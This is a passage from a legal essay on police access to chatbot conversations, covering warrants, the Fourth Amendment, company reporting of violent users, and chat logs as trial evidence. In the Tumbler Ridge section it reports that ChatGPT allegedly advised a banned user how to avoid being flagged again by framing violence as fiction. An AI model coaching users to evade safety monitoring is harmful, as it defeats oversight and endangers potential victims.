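OpenAI can change its own rules, so it matters whether a statute would require a warrant anyway. The main candidate is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits both what the government can demand from companies that hold people's messages and what those companies can disclose voluntarily.

Congress wrote the Act for two kinds of company. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, as an email provider does. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public, as a cloud storage company does. As written, the Act requires police to get a warrant for the contents of messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, or contents held by a computing service, police can instead use a subpoena or a court order that requires less than probable cause, if they notify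 the customer.

Pfefferkorn thinks the Act covers chatbots. This isn't obvious, because an email provider carries a message from one person to another, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to the provider's own machine. She argues that courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications for over 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end, and have treated search queries as contents. She also cites the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt can be a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant."

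If a chatbot provider is a communication service, police need a warrant for recent chats. If it is only a computing service, the Act would allow them to use a subpoena with notice, although the Constitution may not. If it is neither, the Act would not protect the chats, and the company could volunteer them to police without breaking it. Pfefferkorn's arguments make that outcome unlikely, but as she says, chatbots became hugely popular before the courts had a chance to apply the Act's definitions to them.

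### The warrant that began with two prompts

In 2025 Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency, served a warrant on OpenAI to identify a suspect it knew only online. Pfefferkorn describes the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, drawing on the Forbes report that revealed it. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies.

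HSI quoted two of those prompts and ChatGPT's replies in its affidavit, and asked OpenAI who had typed them. The warrant also covered his other conversations and the names, addresses and payment data linked to the account. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect.

The affidavit also hints at how the government classifies chatbots. In it, the agent cited the parts of the Stored Communications Act that cover both communication services and computing services, without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession that the Act applies to OpenAI, but admits that the agent may have pasted in language from his usual template.

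Some people worried that this was a search through everyone's chats, and technically OpenAI may have had to do something like that to find the right account. But the agents already had good reason to suspect one person and lacked only his name. They also had long replies that ChatGPT was very unlikely to have given anyone else, so the risk of identifying an innocent user was small.

A *reverse* search starts without a suspect. Police ask a company to identify everyone who was in a certain place or typed certain words, and hope that the criminal is among them. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who googled a particular street address, which could identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

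OpenAI's ability to find one account from a prompt suggests that it could also list everyone who typed a particular phrase. Its own policy ought to rule out a demand for such a list, since the demand doesn't unambiguously identify any account. Google's history suggests that these demands could increase quickly. The company received its first warrant for data on phones near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

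Companies can resist warrants for user data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026), Google fought a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' Washington headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad", though it had cooperated with earlier warrants in the same investigation.

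### Does the Constitution require a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. But this protection applies only if what the police did counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he voluntarily gave to someone else, so obtaining it is not a search. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the phone numbers a person dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the doctrine covered chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not stop police from getting a suspect's prompts with a subpoena instead of a warrant.

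The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, seven days of records showing which cell sites Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person's life than a list of phone numbers does, and that Carpenter hadn't really "shared" them, because nobody can carry a working phone without producing them.

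*Chatrie* extended that reasoning. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google began with anonymous data, supplied more detail on a shorter list of phones, and finally gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that he had voluntarily exposed his movements by turning on Location History, an optional Google service that recorded his phone's position about every two minutes.

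On 29 June 2026, six justices held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, compared Location History to a personal journal and to the emails, documents and photographs people keep on a company's servers. She wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it by treating the data as Chatrie's property. According to CyberScoop, Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the ruling would "send seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law.

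Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Even if the warrant is invalid, prosecutors may be able to keep the evidence. The trial judge had found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the data under the good-faith exception, which can allow evidence when police reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves defective.

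*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it doesn't settle the law on chat logs. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defence lawyers to combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a provider to hand over the contents of emails. The paper argues that a prompt deserves the same protection because it is a message the user composed and entrusted to a company.

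Kagan said that Chatrie hadn't shared his location in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it. Prosecutors can reasonably reply that a chatbot user does want the company's system to use his message, since otherwise he won't get an answer. On this view, he is more like Miller dealing with his bank than someone sending a private email.

But that argument would probably also exclude Chatrie's location data, which the Court protected even though Google had to process it to offer him a timeline and recommendations. A chat log also fits Kagan's description of a personal journal better than a list of coordinates does. The case for requiring a warrant therefore looks strong, although Suarez and Mieczkowski caution that the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on prompts. Pfefferkorn expects years of litigation over how *Chatrie* applies to AI, partly because many lower courts read *Carpenter*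 narrowly.

Whether obtaining a conversation legally counts as a search may make little difference to a user whose provider already insists on a warrant. It matters more if the provider will accept a subpoena, or if police search everyone's prompts to find an unknown user. A person who wants to challenge this kind of "reverse search" must first persuade a court that it was a search in the legal sense.

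### Why Kim could not stop the warrant

Prosecutors charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge Corporation, with defrauding investors and obtained a warrant to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. On 15 June 2026 his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield, in Manhattan, to quash the warrant. They argued that it was too broad, that it covered the wrong dates, and that the results would reveal privileged work product and the substance of Kim's talks with his lawyers (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*).

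Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, and gave the government two days to reply. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that prosecutors argued a chatbot is not a lawyer, gives no legal advice and offers no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Schofield refused to quash the warrant but did not decide whether the chats were privileged, and left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later.

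That outcome makes sense because a privilege protects particular communications, and a ChatGPT account can contain years of them. Kim said he had used AI tools for "case-related research". Even if all of that research was privileged, the privilege would not cover a message about investors' money that he had typed before he knew of any investigation, so someone has to look at the chats to separate the privileged ones from the rest.

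In federal cases, the government often has a filter team check the records for privileged material before the trial prosecutors see them. The team consists of prosecutors and agents who have no other role in the case. They look for signs of privilege, such as a lawyer's name, set aside anything that may be protected, and pass on the rest. The defence can usually object to the team's choices, and the judge settles any disagreement. If a privileged chat still reaches the trial prosecutors, the defence can ask the judge to exclude it.

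Defence lawyers have good reason to be uneasy when government employees screen a defendant's chats for material that may be privileged, since the same government is prosecuting him. A judge can appoint a special master to do the screening instead. Chats are harder to sort than emails. A search for a law firm's email address will find most messages between a client and his lawyer, but a defendant who asks ChatGPT to test his alibi may never mention a lawyer.

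### How often governments ask

The companies' own reports give some idea of the scale. The figures in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where the company has published that number.

| Company and period | Requests for non-content data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
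| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the company's latest figures, which show 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from the 13 OpenAI reported for the second half of 2024. That is still a tiny number for a service that, by OpenAI's count, about one in ten people worldwide use every week. The growth may reflect ChatGPT's popularity as well as greater police interest, and the figures don't show how many of the users concerned had said anything about a crime.

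A single request can cover several people. The 62 content requests that OpenAI met in the second half of 2025 covered 84 accounts, and the company also disclosed non-content data for 307 accounts. The two content requests to Anthropic in late 2025 covered eight accounts. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts, and these requests may have been the first step towards a warrant.

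Neither company's main figures include national security demands, because the government allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, so it may have received anywhere from none to more than all its other content requests combined.

The gap between requests and disclosures is widest for emergencies. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It doesn't say whether the other nine fell short of its standard or it had nothing useful to give.

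## When does the company report a user on its own initiative?

OpenAI reported Darren Zhou to the FBI without being asked. It could do so because it scans users' messages for signs of violence.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides when to report a user to police. Automated systems analyse users' messages and behaviour, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and tools that compare uploaded files with known illegal ones. When these systems flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or escalate the case. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further, using structured criteria to assess the risk and consulting mental health experts on difficult cases.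 It notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

Few cases get that far. Even when OpenAI bans someone for violence, it usually tells nobody else, and the user can appeal.

OpenAI does not define "imminent" or "credible" in the post, but it says a user need not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. This makes sense, since people planning violence don't always state these details. It also makes it hard for a user to know in advance what will lead the company to report him to the police.

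OpenAI's wording on reporting users to police has become firmer. In August 2025 the company said it "may refer" a case to police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai reported at the time that the statement angered many users. By April 2026 "may refer" had become "notify", and the harm no longer had to be serious or physical. The change in wording doesn't show whether reviewers now report more people.

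OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company's 2025 policy was to direct them to crisis lines and, out of respect for their privacy, not to refer them to police automatically. OpenAI has since let parents link their account to a teenager's, and it may notify those parents if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

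### The FBI referral in Florida

Zhou's messages fit OpenAI's threshold unusually well. Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst, began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 about his breakup with his girlfriend of six months. He planned to wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. He wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month."

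She apparently didn't know about the threats. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, says Zhou confirmed this to ChatGPT. But she was afraid of him, and had broken up with him by phone for that reason.

The referral was slow, at least from her point of view. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* dates the threat to March, but federal agents didn't give Zhou's chats to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office until May. If those dates are right, his deadline had passed more than a month before deputies checked on her. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

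The deputies received only Zhou's side of the conversation. One deputy who read it saw "rehearsal and planning" rather than emotional outbursts. He may well have been right, but without ChatGPT's replies he couldn't tell whether Zhou had volunteered each detail or ChatGPT had prompted him for it. Zhou had also told ChatGPT that he had firearms, which his lawyer later said was untrue. An OpenAI reviewer, who sees only text, has no good way to check such a claim.

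His plea deal spared him prison and a felony conviction. He must wear an electronic monitor for two years, attend a programme for abusers and stay away from guns. The judge accepted the deal only after the former girlfriend agreed to it.

The referral stopped a man who was already using a series of disposable phone numbers to harass a woman, though nobody can know whether it prevented a murder. Such referrals are still rare, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report.

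### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

According to a lawsuit that Bond (2026) quotes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the company's software had picked out her account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, because of "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the company considered alerting police in 2025 and contacted them after the attack.

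OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold at the time. The people suing it allege that its Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision.

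One of those complaints makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not claim first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. In the statement she quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a report. Whether they did matters more than who may have overruled them, because if they did, the software and the human review both worked as intended and the failure came at the last step.

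Closing the account may also have made Van Rootselaar harder to detect. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* summarises a Mother Jones investigation, which found that OpenAI had banned her first account for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her on how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. If this is accurate, she learned from the ban, with ChatGPT's help, to hide the signs that OpenAI's systems check for.

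### Who sued, and what OpenAI says in reply

The first lawsuit came from Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, survived with catastrophic brain injuries. Edmonds filed it in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on 9 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In April the families of seven victims, including Maya's, sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Futurism reported that Maya's California suit replaced the Canadian one.

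Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province then sued too. By November there were 41 suits, including one from the school district.

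The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent, sold a dangerous product, failed to notify police and aided the attack. OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that the witnesses and much of the evidence were there, beyond a California court's power to subpoena (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December.

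OpenAI filed its second motion on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims First Amendment protection for chatbot conversations and denies that it had any duty to warn the police. OpenAI also argues that the law on defective products doesn't apply because ChatGPT is an online service, and says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district say the full record contains more than 29,000 messages, so OpenAI must have either counted only part of the record or counted messages differently. Also, a user who had learned to leave out real places would not have named her school.

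OpenAI tried to keep that record sealed, but on 3 December Corley ordered its release with narrow redactions, for example of advice about making weapons.

Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI told Global News in April that since the shooting it had strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats, improved its detection of people who return after a ban, and changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. This is the company's own account, and under the firmer wording of April 2026 OpenAI still decides what is credible.

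### Confessions to past crimes

OpenAI's threshold concerns future harm. A man who tells ChatGPT that he beat someone up last year has not described an imminent risk of harm. OpenAI's April post doesn't mention confessions to past crimes. Ryan Schaefer's hour of admissions about the damaged cars would not have met the threshold, because he had already gone home and nobody was in danger.

The difference is whether someone is in danger, not whether the act is in the past. "I locked her in the basement yesterday" confesses to a past act but also describes an emergency. A user's confession to a series of rapes is good evidence that he may commit another. OpenAI's flexible criteria would let it report either of them.

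Other companies describe their powers in broader terms. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Meta says it may share information with police when it believes this is reasonably necessary to "detect, prevent, and address fraud and other illegal activity", which could easily cover an old crime. Google's general privacy policy has long allowed disclosure to protect the safety of its users or the public, and Anthropic's has allowed it where the company thinks someone's health or safety requires it. None of these clauses requires the company to report anyone, sets a threshold like OpenAI's, or mentions confessions specifically. A confession to an old burglary is therefore unlikely to prompt a report, but the companies don't promise not to report it.

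### What the law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies can volunteer to the government but makes an exception for emergencies. A company may, but need not, disclose messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. As AppSo points out, the Act also doesn't set a specific safety standard for companies.

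Reporting an old crime is harder to justify under the Act. One exception lets a company give police messages that appear to concern a crime, but only if it obtained them inadvertently. OpenAI would struggle to use that exception because it looks for such messages on purpose. It might instead argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted its terms.

All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn thinks it does. OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She did not rule that the Act can never apply. If a later court rules that it can't, the Act will not stop OpenAI from reporting old crimes too.

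The clearest reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires an online provider that learns of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The duty covers past crimes, since a photograph of abuse is evidence that the abuse has already happened. But a company must report only what it knows about, and the law does not require it to search. The statute defines providers by the same two categories as the Stored Communications Act, so the uncertainty about whether chatbots fit them affects both laws.

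American law does not require people to report most other crimes they hear about. Ohio is unusual in making it an offence to know of a felony and fail to report it. Even there, a company probably does not "know" of a crime just because a stranger typed that he had committed one.

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 leave this gap open. One requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require them to tell police about threats to other people. The other requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which are dangerous failures involving their models, not threats by users. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond in September that nobody checks the safety systems except the companies that profit from them. He wants an independent authority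 to oversee the companies.

### The therapist's duty to protect

In California, a therapist who ignored a message like Zhou's could be liable for what followed. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, found him rational and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

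In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, such as by warning them or telling the police. The court wrote that the "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." A later California statute limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

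A plaintiff whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge attack relies on this duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). This argument is strong on the wording of the statute. The therapist's duty also depends on a relationship with a particular patient, whom the therapist is trained to assess, whereas OpenAI's reviewers first encounter a user through a flagged conversation.

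Still, the analogy has some force. The *Tarasoff* court imposed the duty partly because the therapist had information the victim lacked that could save a life. OpenAI had that kind of information about Zhou's former girlfriend. If the plaintiffs are right about what its investigators concluded, it also had such information about Van Rootselaar.

Even if the therapist's duty did apply to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have trouble showing that there was an identifiable victim, as the duty requires. Van Rootselaar reportedly discussed a mall in 2025 and then attacked her family and a school. Zhou's case fits the rule far better because he had one woman in mind and knew which gym she used.

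The therapist's duty also draws much the same line as OpenAI between threats and past crimes. A patient who says he will kill his neighbour may trigger it. If he says he killed a man ten years ago and shows no sign of doing so again, his therapist generally has no duty to tell anyone, and confidentiality will often forbid it. (Child abuse is the main exception, because every state requires therapists to report it.)

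### Should companies have to report more?

The argument for a wider duty is that a company that already reads its users' threats can report the worst of them to the police with little extra effort, and people may die if it wrongly stays silent. OpenAI sets its own threshold, applies it in private and explains a decision only when something goes wrong. A legal duty would at least set the same threshold for everyone and let a court examine how a company had applied it.

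False alarms are the main difficulty, because almost nobody who types something violent is about to hurt anyone. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot in a given week and one in a million of them, or 800 people, is about to attack someone. Software that catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would find 720 dangerous people and about 80,000 harmless ones, or roughly 110 false alarms for every real threat. These numbers are invented, and real software may do better or worse, but false alarms would still far outnumber real threats across a wide range of plausible numbers.

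Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms but not all, because a novelist's murder plot or an angry man's fantasy can look a lot like a plan. A mistaken report does real damage if it sends armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from the law firm that represents the families, mentions the concern that too many referrals could distress young people when police arrive unannounced. The firm plainly considers this a weak reason for silence in Van Rootselaar's case, but it is a better reason for keeping the general threshold high.

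A wider duty to report might also stop people from typing the messages it depends on. Someone frightened by his own thoughts of hurting his wife might tell a chatbot because he can't face telling a person. If he expects the police to visit, he may tell nobody and lose whatever chance he had of being steered to a doctor.

Some evidence for this comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule at different times. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One study can't settle the question, since states differ in many other ways that affect murder rates, and chatbot users may not react as patients do. But it is a good reason not to assume that a duty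 to report saves lives.

Levenson reports that Altman told an interviewer in 2025 he was willing to "compromise some privacy for collective safety", but feared that governments take this "way too far". He has an obvious interest in avoiding new duties, but the lawsuits already push his company towards reporting more. By September 2026 Bond had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms. A company that fears being sued over another case like Tumbler Ridge has a strong reason to report doubtful cases, because a false alarm mostly harms the user.

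A law that made companies *search* for threats could also make the evidence they found harder to use in court. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, so OpenAI can scan chats without a warrant. If Congress ordered it to scan them, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the government and ask the judge to exclude what it found.

The more promising option is a narrow duty to report a threat once a company's reviewers have judged it credible and imminent. This would require no extra scanning and would produce far fewer false alarms than reporting every flag. It might have applied to Van Rootselaar in June 2025, depending on what OpenAI's investigators concluded. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers or telling them not to write down their conclusions. Lawmakers would therefore probably have to require a minimum amount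 of review too, which would bring back part of the constitutional problem.

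## What can the messages prove at trial?

Prosecutors who have a chat log still need a judge's permission to show it to the jury. In federal court, the judge applies the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied with changes. The rules are fairly permissive, so most chat logs that aren't privileged will probably be admitted. It is harder to say what the messages prove.

### Getting the log in front of a jury

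Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. One way to measure this is to compare how often guilty and innocent people would send a given message. If 2 percent of murderers and 1 percent of everyone else would type a certain question, typing it doubles the odds that a person is a murderer. That satisfies Rule 401, but odds of one in a thousand would rise only to two in a thousand. If only one innocent person in 100,000 would type it, the question multiplies the odds by 2,000. Nobody has real figures like these, but the arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether curiosity alone could explain a message.

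*When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old in Virginia who asked Snapchat's chatbot, "What if I shot them if they step on my property with hostile intent?" He later received 25 years for first-degree murder. The question alone would prove very little, since many nervous homeowners might ask the same thing.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tempts jurors to convict the defendant for something other than the crime, such as being an unpleasant person, not just because it hurts his case. Years of private chats contain a lot of material that could tempt jurors in this way. At Rinderknecht's first trial, Judge Hwang sensibly let in his prompts but not ChatGPT's pictures, which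 might have alarmed jurors without telling them much more about him.

Prosecutors in that trial used thousands of the defendant's ChatGPT comments and other digital records to portray him as angry. An expert, Kevin Kelm, testified that such behaviour was consistent with a "societal revenge motivated" arsonist, according to AP's *Mistrial Declared After Jury Deadlocks In Arson Trial* (2026). Rule 404 allows evidence of motive but forbids arguing that a defendant probably committed the crime because he has a bad character, and it can be hard to tell an argument about motive from one about character.

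At least one juror complained that the government was judging Rinderknecht by "little bits and parts and pieces" of his life, according to PJ Media's *Trial of Luigi Mangione Fan Boy Charged With Starting Palisades Precursor Fire* (2026). *Переписка с ChatGPT с «доказательствами» не помогла в деле о смертельном пожаре*, from the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, reports that a juror told a local television station she talks to ChatGPT all the time. Jurors who use chatbots may be less shocked by a defendant's chat logs than lawyers expect.

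### Proving who typed it

Under Rule 901, prosecutors must offer enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the log is what they claim it is. This standard is low, but some logs might not meet it. When Craig Ball, a Texas lawyer and expert on electronic evidence, exported his own ChatGPT history for ABA Journal's *Can generative AI prompts be used for evidence?* in early 2024, the file lacked his name and proper timestamps. Records that police obtain from the company are better because they come with account details. Since 2017 a qualified person has been able to certify electronic records in writing instead of coming to court.

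Such a certificate can show that an account sent a message, but not who typed it. Couples and housemates share chatbot accounts, and a teenager may use a parent's. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court threw out a conviction because prosecutors had relied on a social media profile with the defendant's name and photograph without showing that he created it.

Prosecutors had to address authorship in the case of Darron Lee, a former professional American football player charged with murdering his fiancée, Gabriella Perpétuo, in Tennessee. The Root's *Ex-NFL Star Asked ChatGPT for Advice After Allegedly Doing the Unthinkable* reports that the ChatGPT account they attribute to him was in the name "Xander Lee" and that his middle name is Alexander. The name alone is weak evidence that he wrote the messages. Their content is stronger evidence, because they describe an injured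 fiancée who would not wake up, and few people other than Lee could have been typing that at the time.

Authorship is easiest to prove when the chat coincides with something else the defendant was doing. Rinderknecht typed the cigarette question during his own 911 call, so he could hardly claim that a housemate wrote it.

### Hearsay, and the rest of the conversation

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Judges normally exclude it, but Rule 801(d)(2)(A) exempts a party's own statement when the other side offers it. Prosecutors can therefore read out a defendant's prompts even if he never testifies and didn't realise when he typed them that they could harm him. The usual justification is that a party can fairly be expected to explain his own words.

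A party can't use the exception to introduce his own statements, as Indiana University explains in a guide for law students. Lee allegedly told ChatGPT that Perpétuo's injuries were "self inflicted". If his lawyers offered that message to prove that she had hurt herself, prosecutors could object to it as hearsay.

But prosecutors can offer the same message to show that Lee was lying. He allegedly told officers that she had fallen in the shower, and asked ChatGPT which injuries would fit such a fall. A detective testified at a preliminary hearing in March 2026 that there was blood in almost every room of the house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT is evidence in murder trial of ex-NFL, Ohio State star* (2026). Lee never confessed in the messages, but they are useful to the prosecution because his story apparently changed and did not fit the blood in the house.

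Rule 106, the rule of completeness, prevents either side from quoting too selectively. If prosecutors introduce part of a statement, the defence can require them to introduce any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. Courts used to disagree about whether the defence could do this when the missing part was hearsay. An amendment that took effect in December 2023, listed in the U.S. Courts edition of the rules, settled that it can.

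The meaning of a message often depends on the chatbot's reply before it. Abugharbieh's alleged question "How would they find out" could be innocent on its own. Levenson reports that he typed it after ChatGPT said that putting a human in a garbage bag sounded dangerous, which makes it look much worse. In other cases the missing part will help the defendant, perhaps because he wrote "I'm joking" two lines later. Zhou's lawyers could have used the rule to ask for ChatGPT's half of his conversations, which the deputies who arrested him never received.

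Rule 106 doesn't require the jury to read everything the defendant ever typed, and it can't recover lost messages. A ChatGPT user can edit a prompt or request a new reply, so a printout may show only one of several versions of the conversation.

### Why nobody has to warn the user

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court required police to tell a suspect in custody about his rights to silence and to a lawyer before questioning him. That rule doesn't apply to a man typing to ChatGPT at home, because he is not in custody and OpenAI is not the police. His messages are admissible even if nobody has warned him. ChatGPT did warn Schaefer that his messages could become evidence, but the law didn't require it to.

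A defendant can also argue that a confession was involuntary, though the Supreme Court made this difficult in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986). Francis Connelly, who had schizophrenia, walked up to a Denver police officer and confessed to a murder. He later told a psychiatrist that the voice of God had ordered him to confess or kill himself. The Court held that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution only if the police coerced it, and left reliability to the rules of evidence. Someone who confesses to a chatbot because of a delusion therefore has no constitutional objection if the police were not involved.

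English law may be more helpful to a defendant. Under section 76 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge must exclude a confession that may have resulted from "anything said or done" that was likely to make it unreliable. The statute doesn't limit this to the words or acts of police, so the defendant could at least argue that it covers a chatbot's leading questions.

In 2025 *404 Media* reported that a company called Massive Blue was selling AI personas to American police, who could use them to chat with suspects online. Such a persona probably wouldn't have to give the *Miranda* warning. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), an undercover agent in a jail posed as an inmate and got Lloyd Perkins to describe a murder. The Supreme Court held that the agent didn't have to warn Perkins, because a man who thinks he is talking to a fellow prisoner doesn't feel the pressure of a police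 interrogation. The same reasoning would cover a suspect who thinks he is talking to a sympathetic companion app.

The answer changes if the suspect knows he is dealing with the police. If officers sat an arrested man in front of a police chatbot that questioned him about a burglary, he would be in custody and under interrogation, so they would almost certainly have to warn him of his rights first.

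Once prosecutors have formally charged someone, the government may not deliberately draw statements about the charged crime out of him without his lawyer, under *Massiah v. United States* (1964). The Court applied this rule to a paid informant in a defendant's jail in *United States v. Henry* (1980). A police-run bot that asked an indicted man about the crime would break the rule, and so would a private company's bot if the police had told the company what to ask. *Kuhlmann v. Wilson* (1986) allows the government to use an informant who merely listens, but chatbots often end their replies with a question, so the government would have trouble arguing that one merely listened.

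None of this protects a defendant who discusses his case with an ordinary chatbot after his arrest, unless the company is acting for the police.

### The corroboration rule

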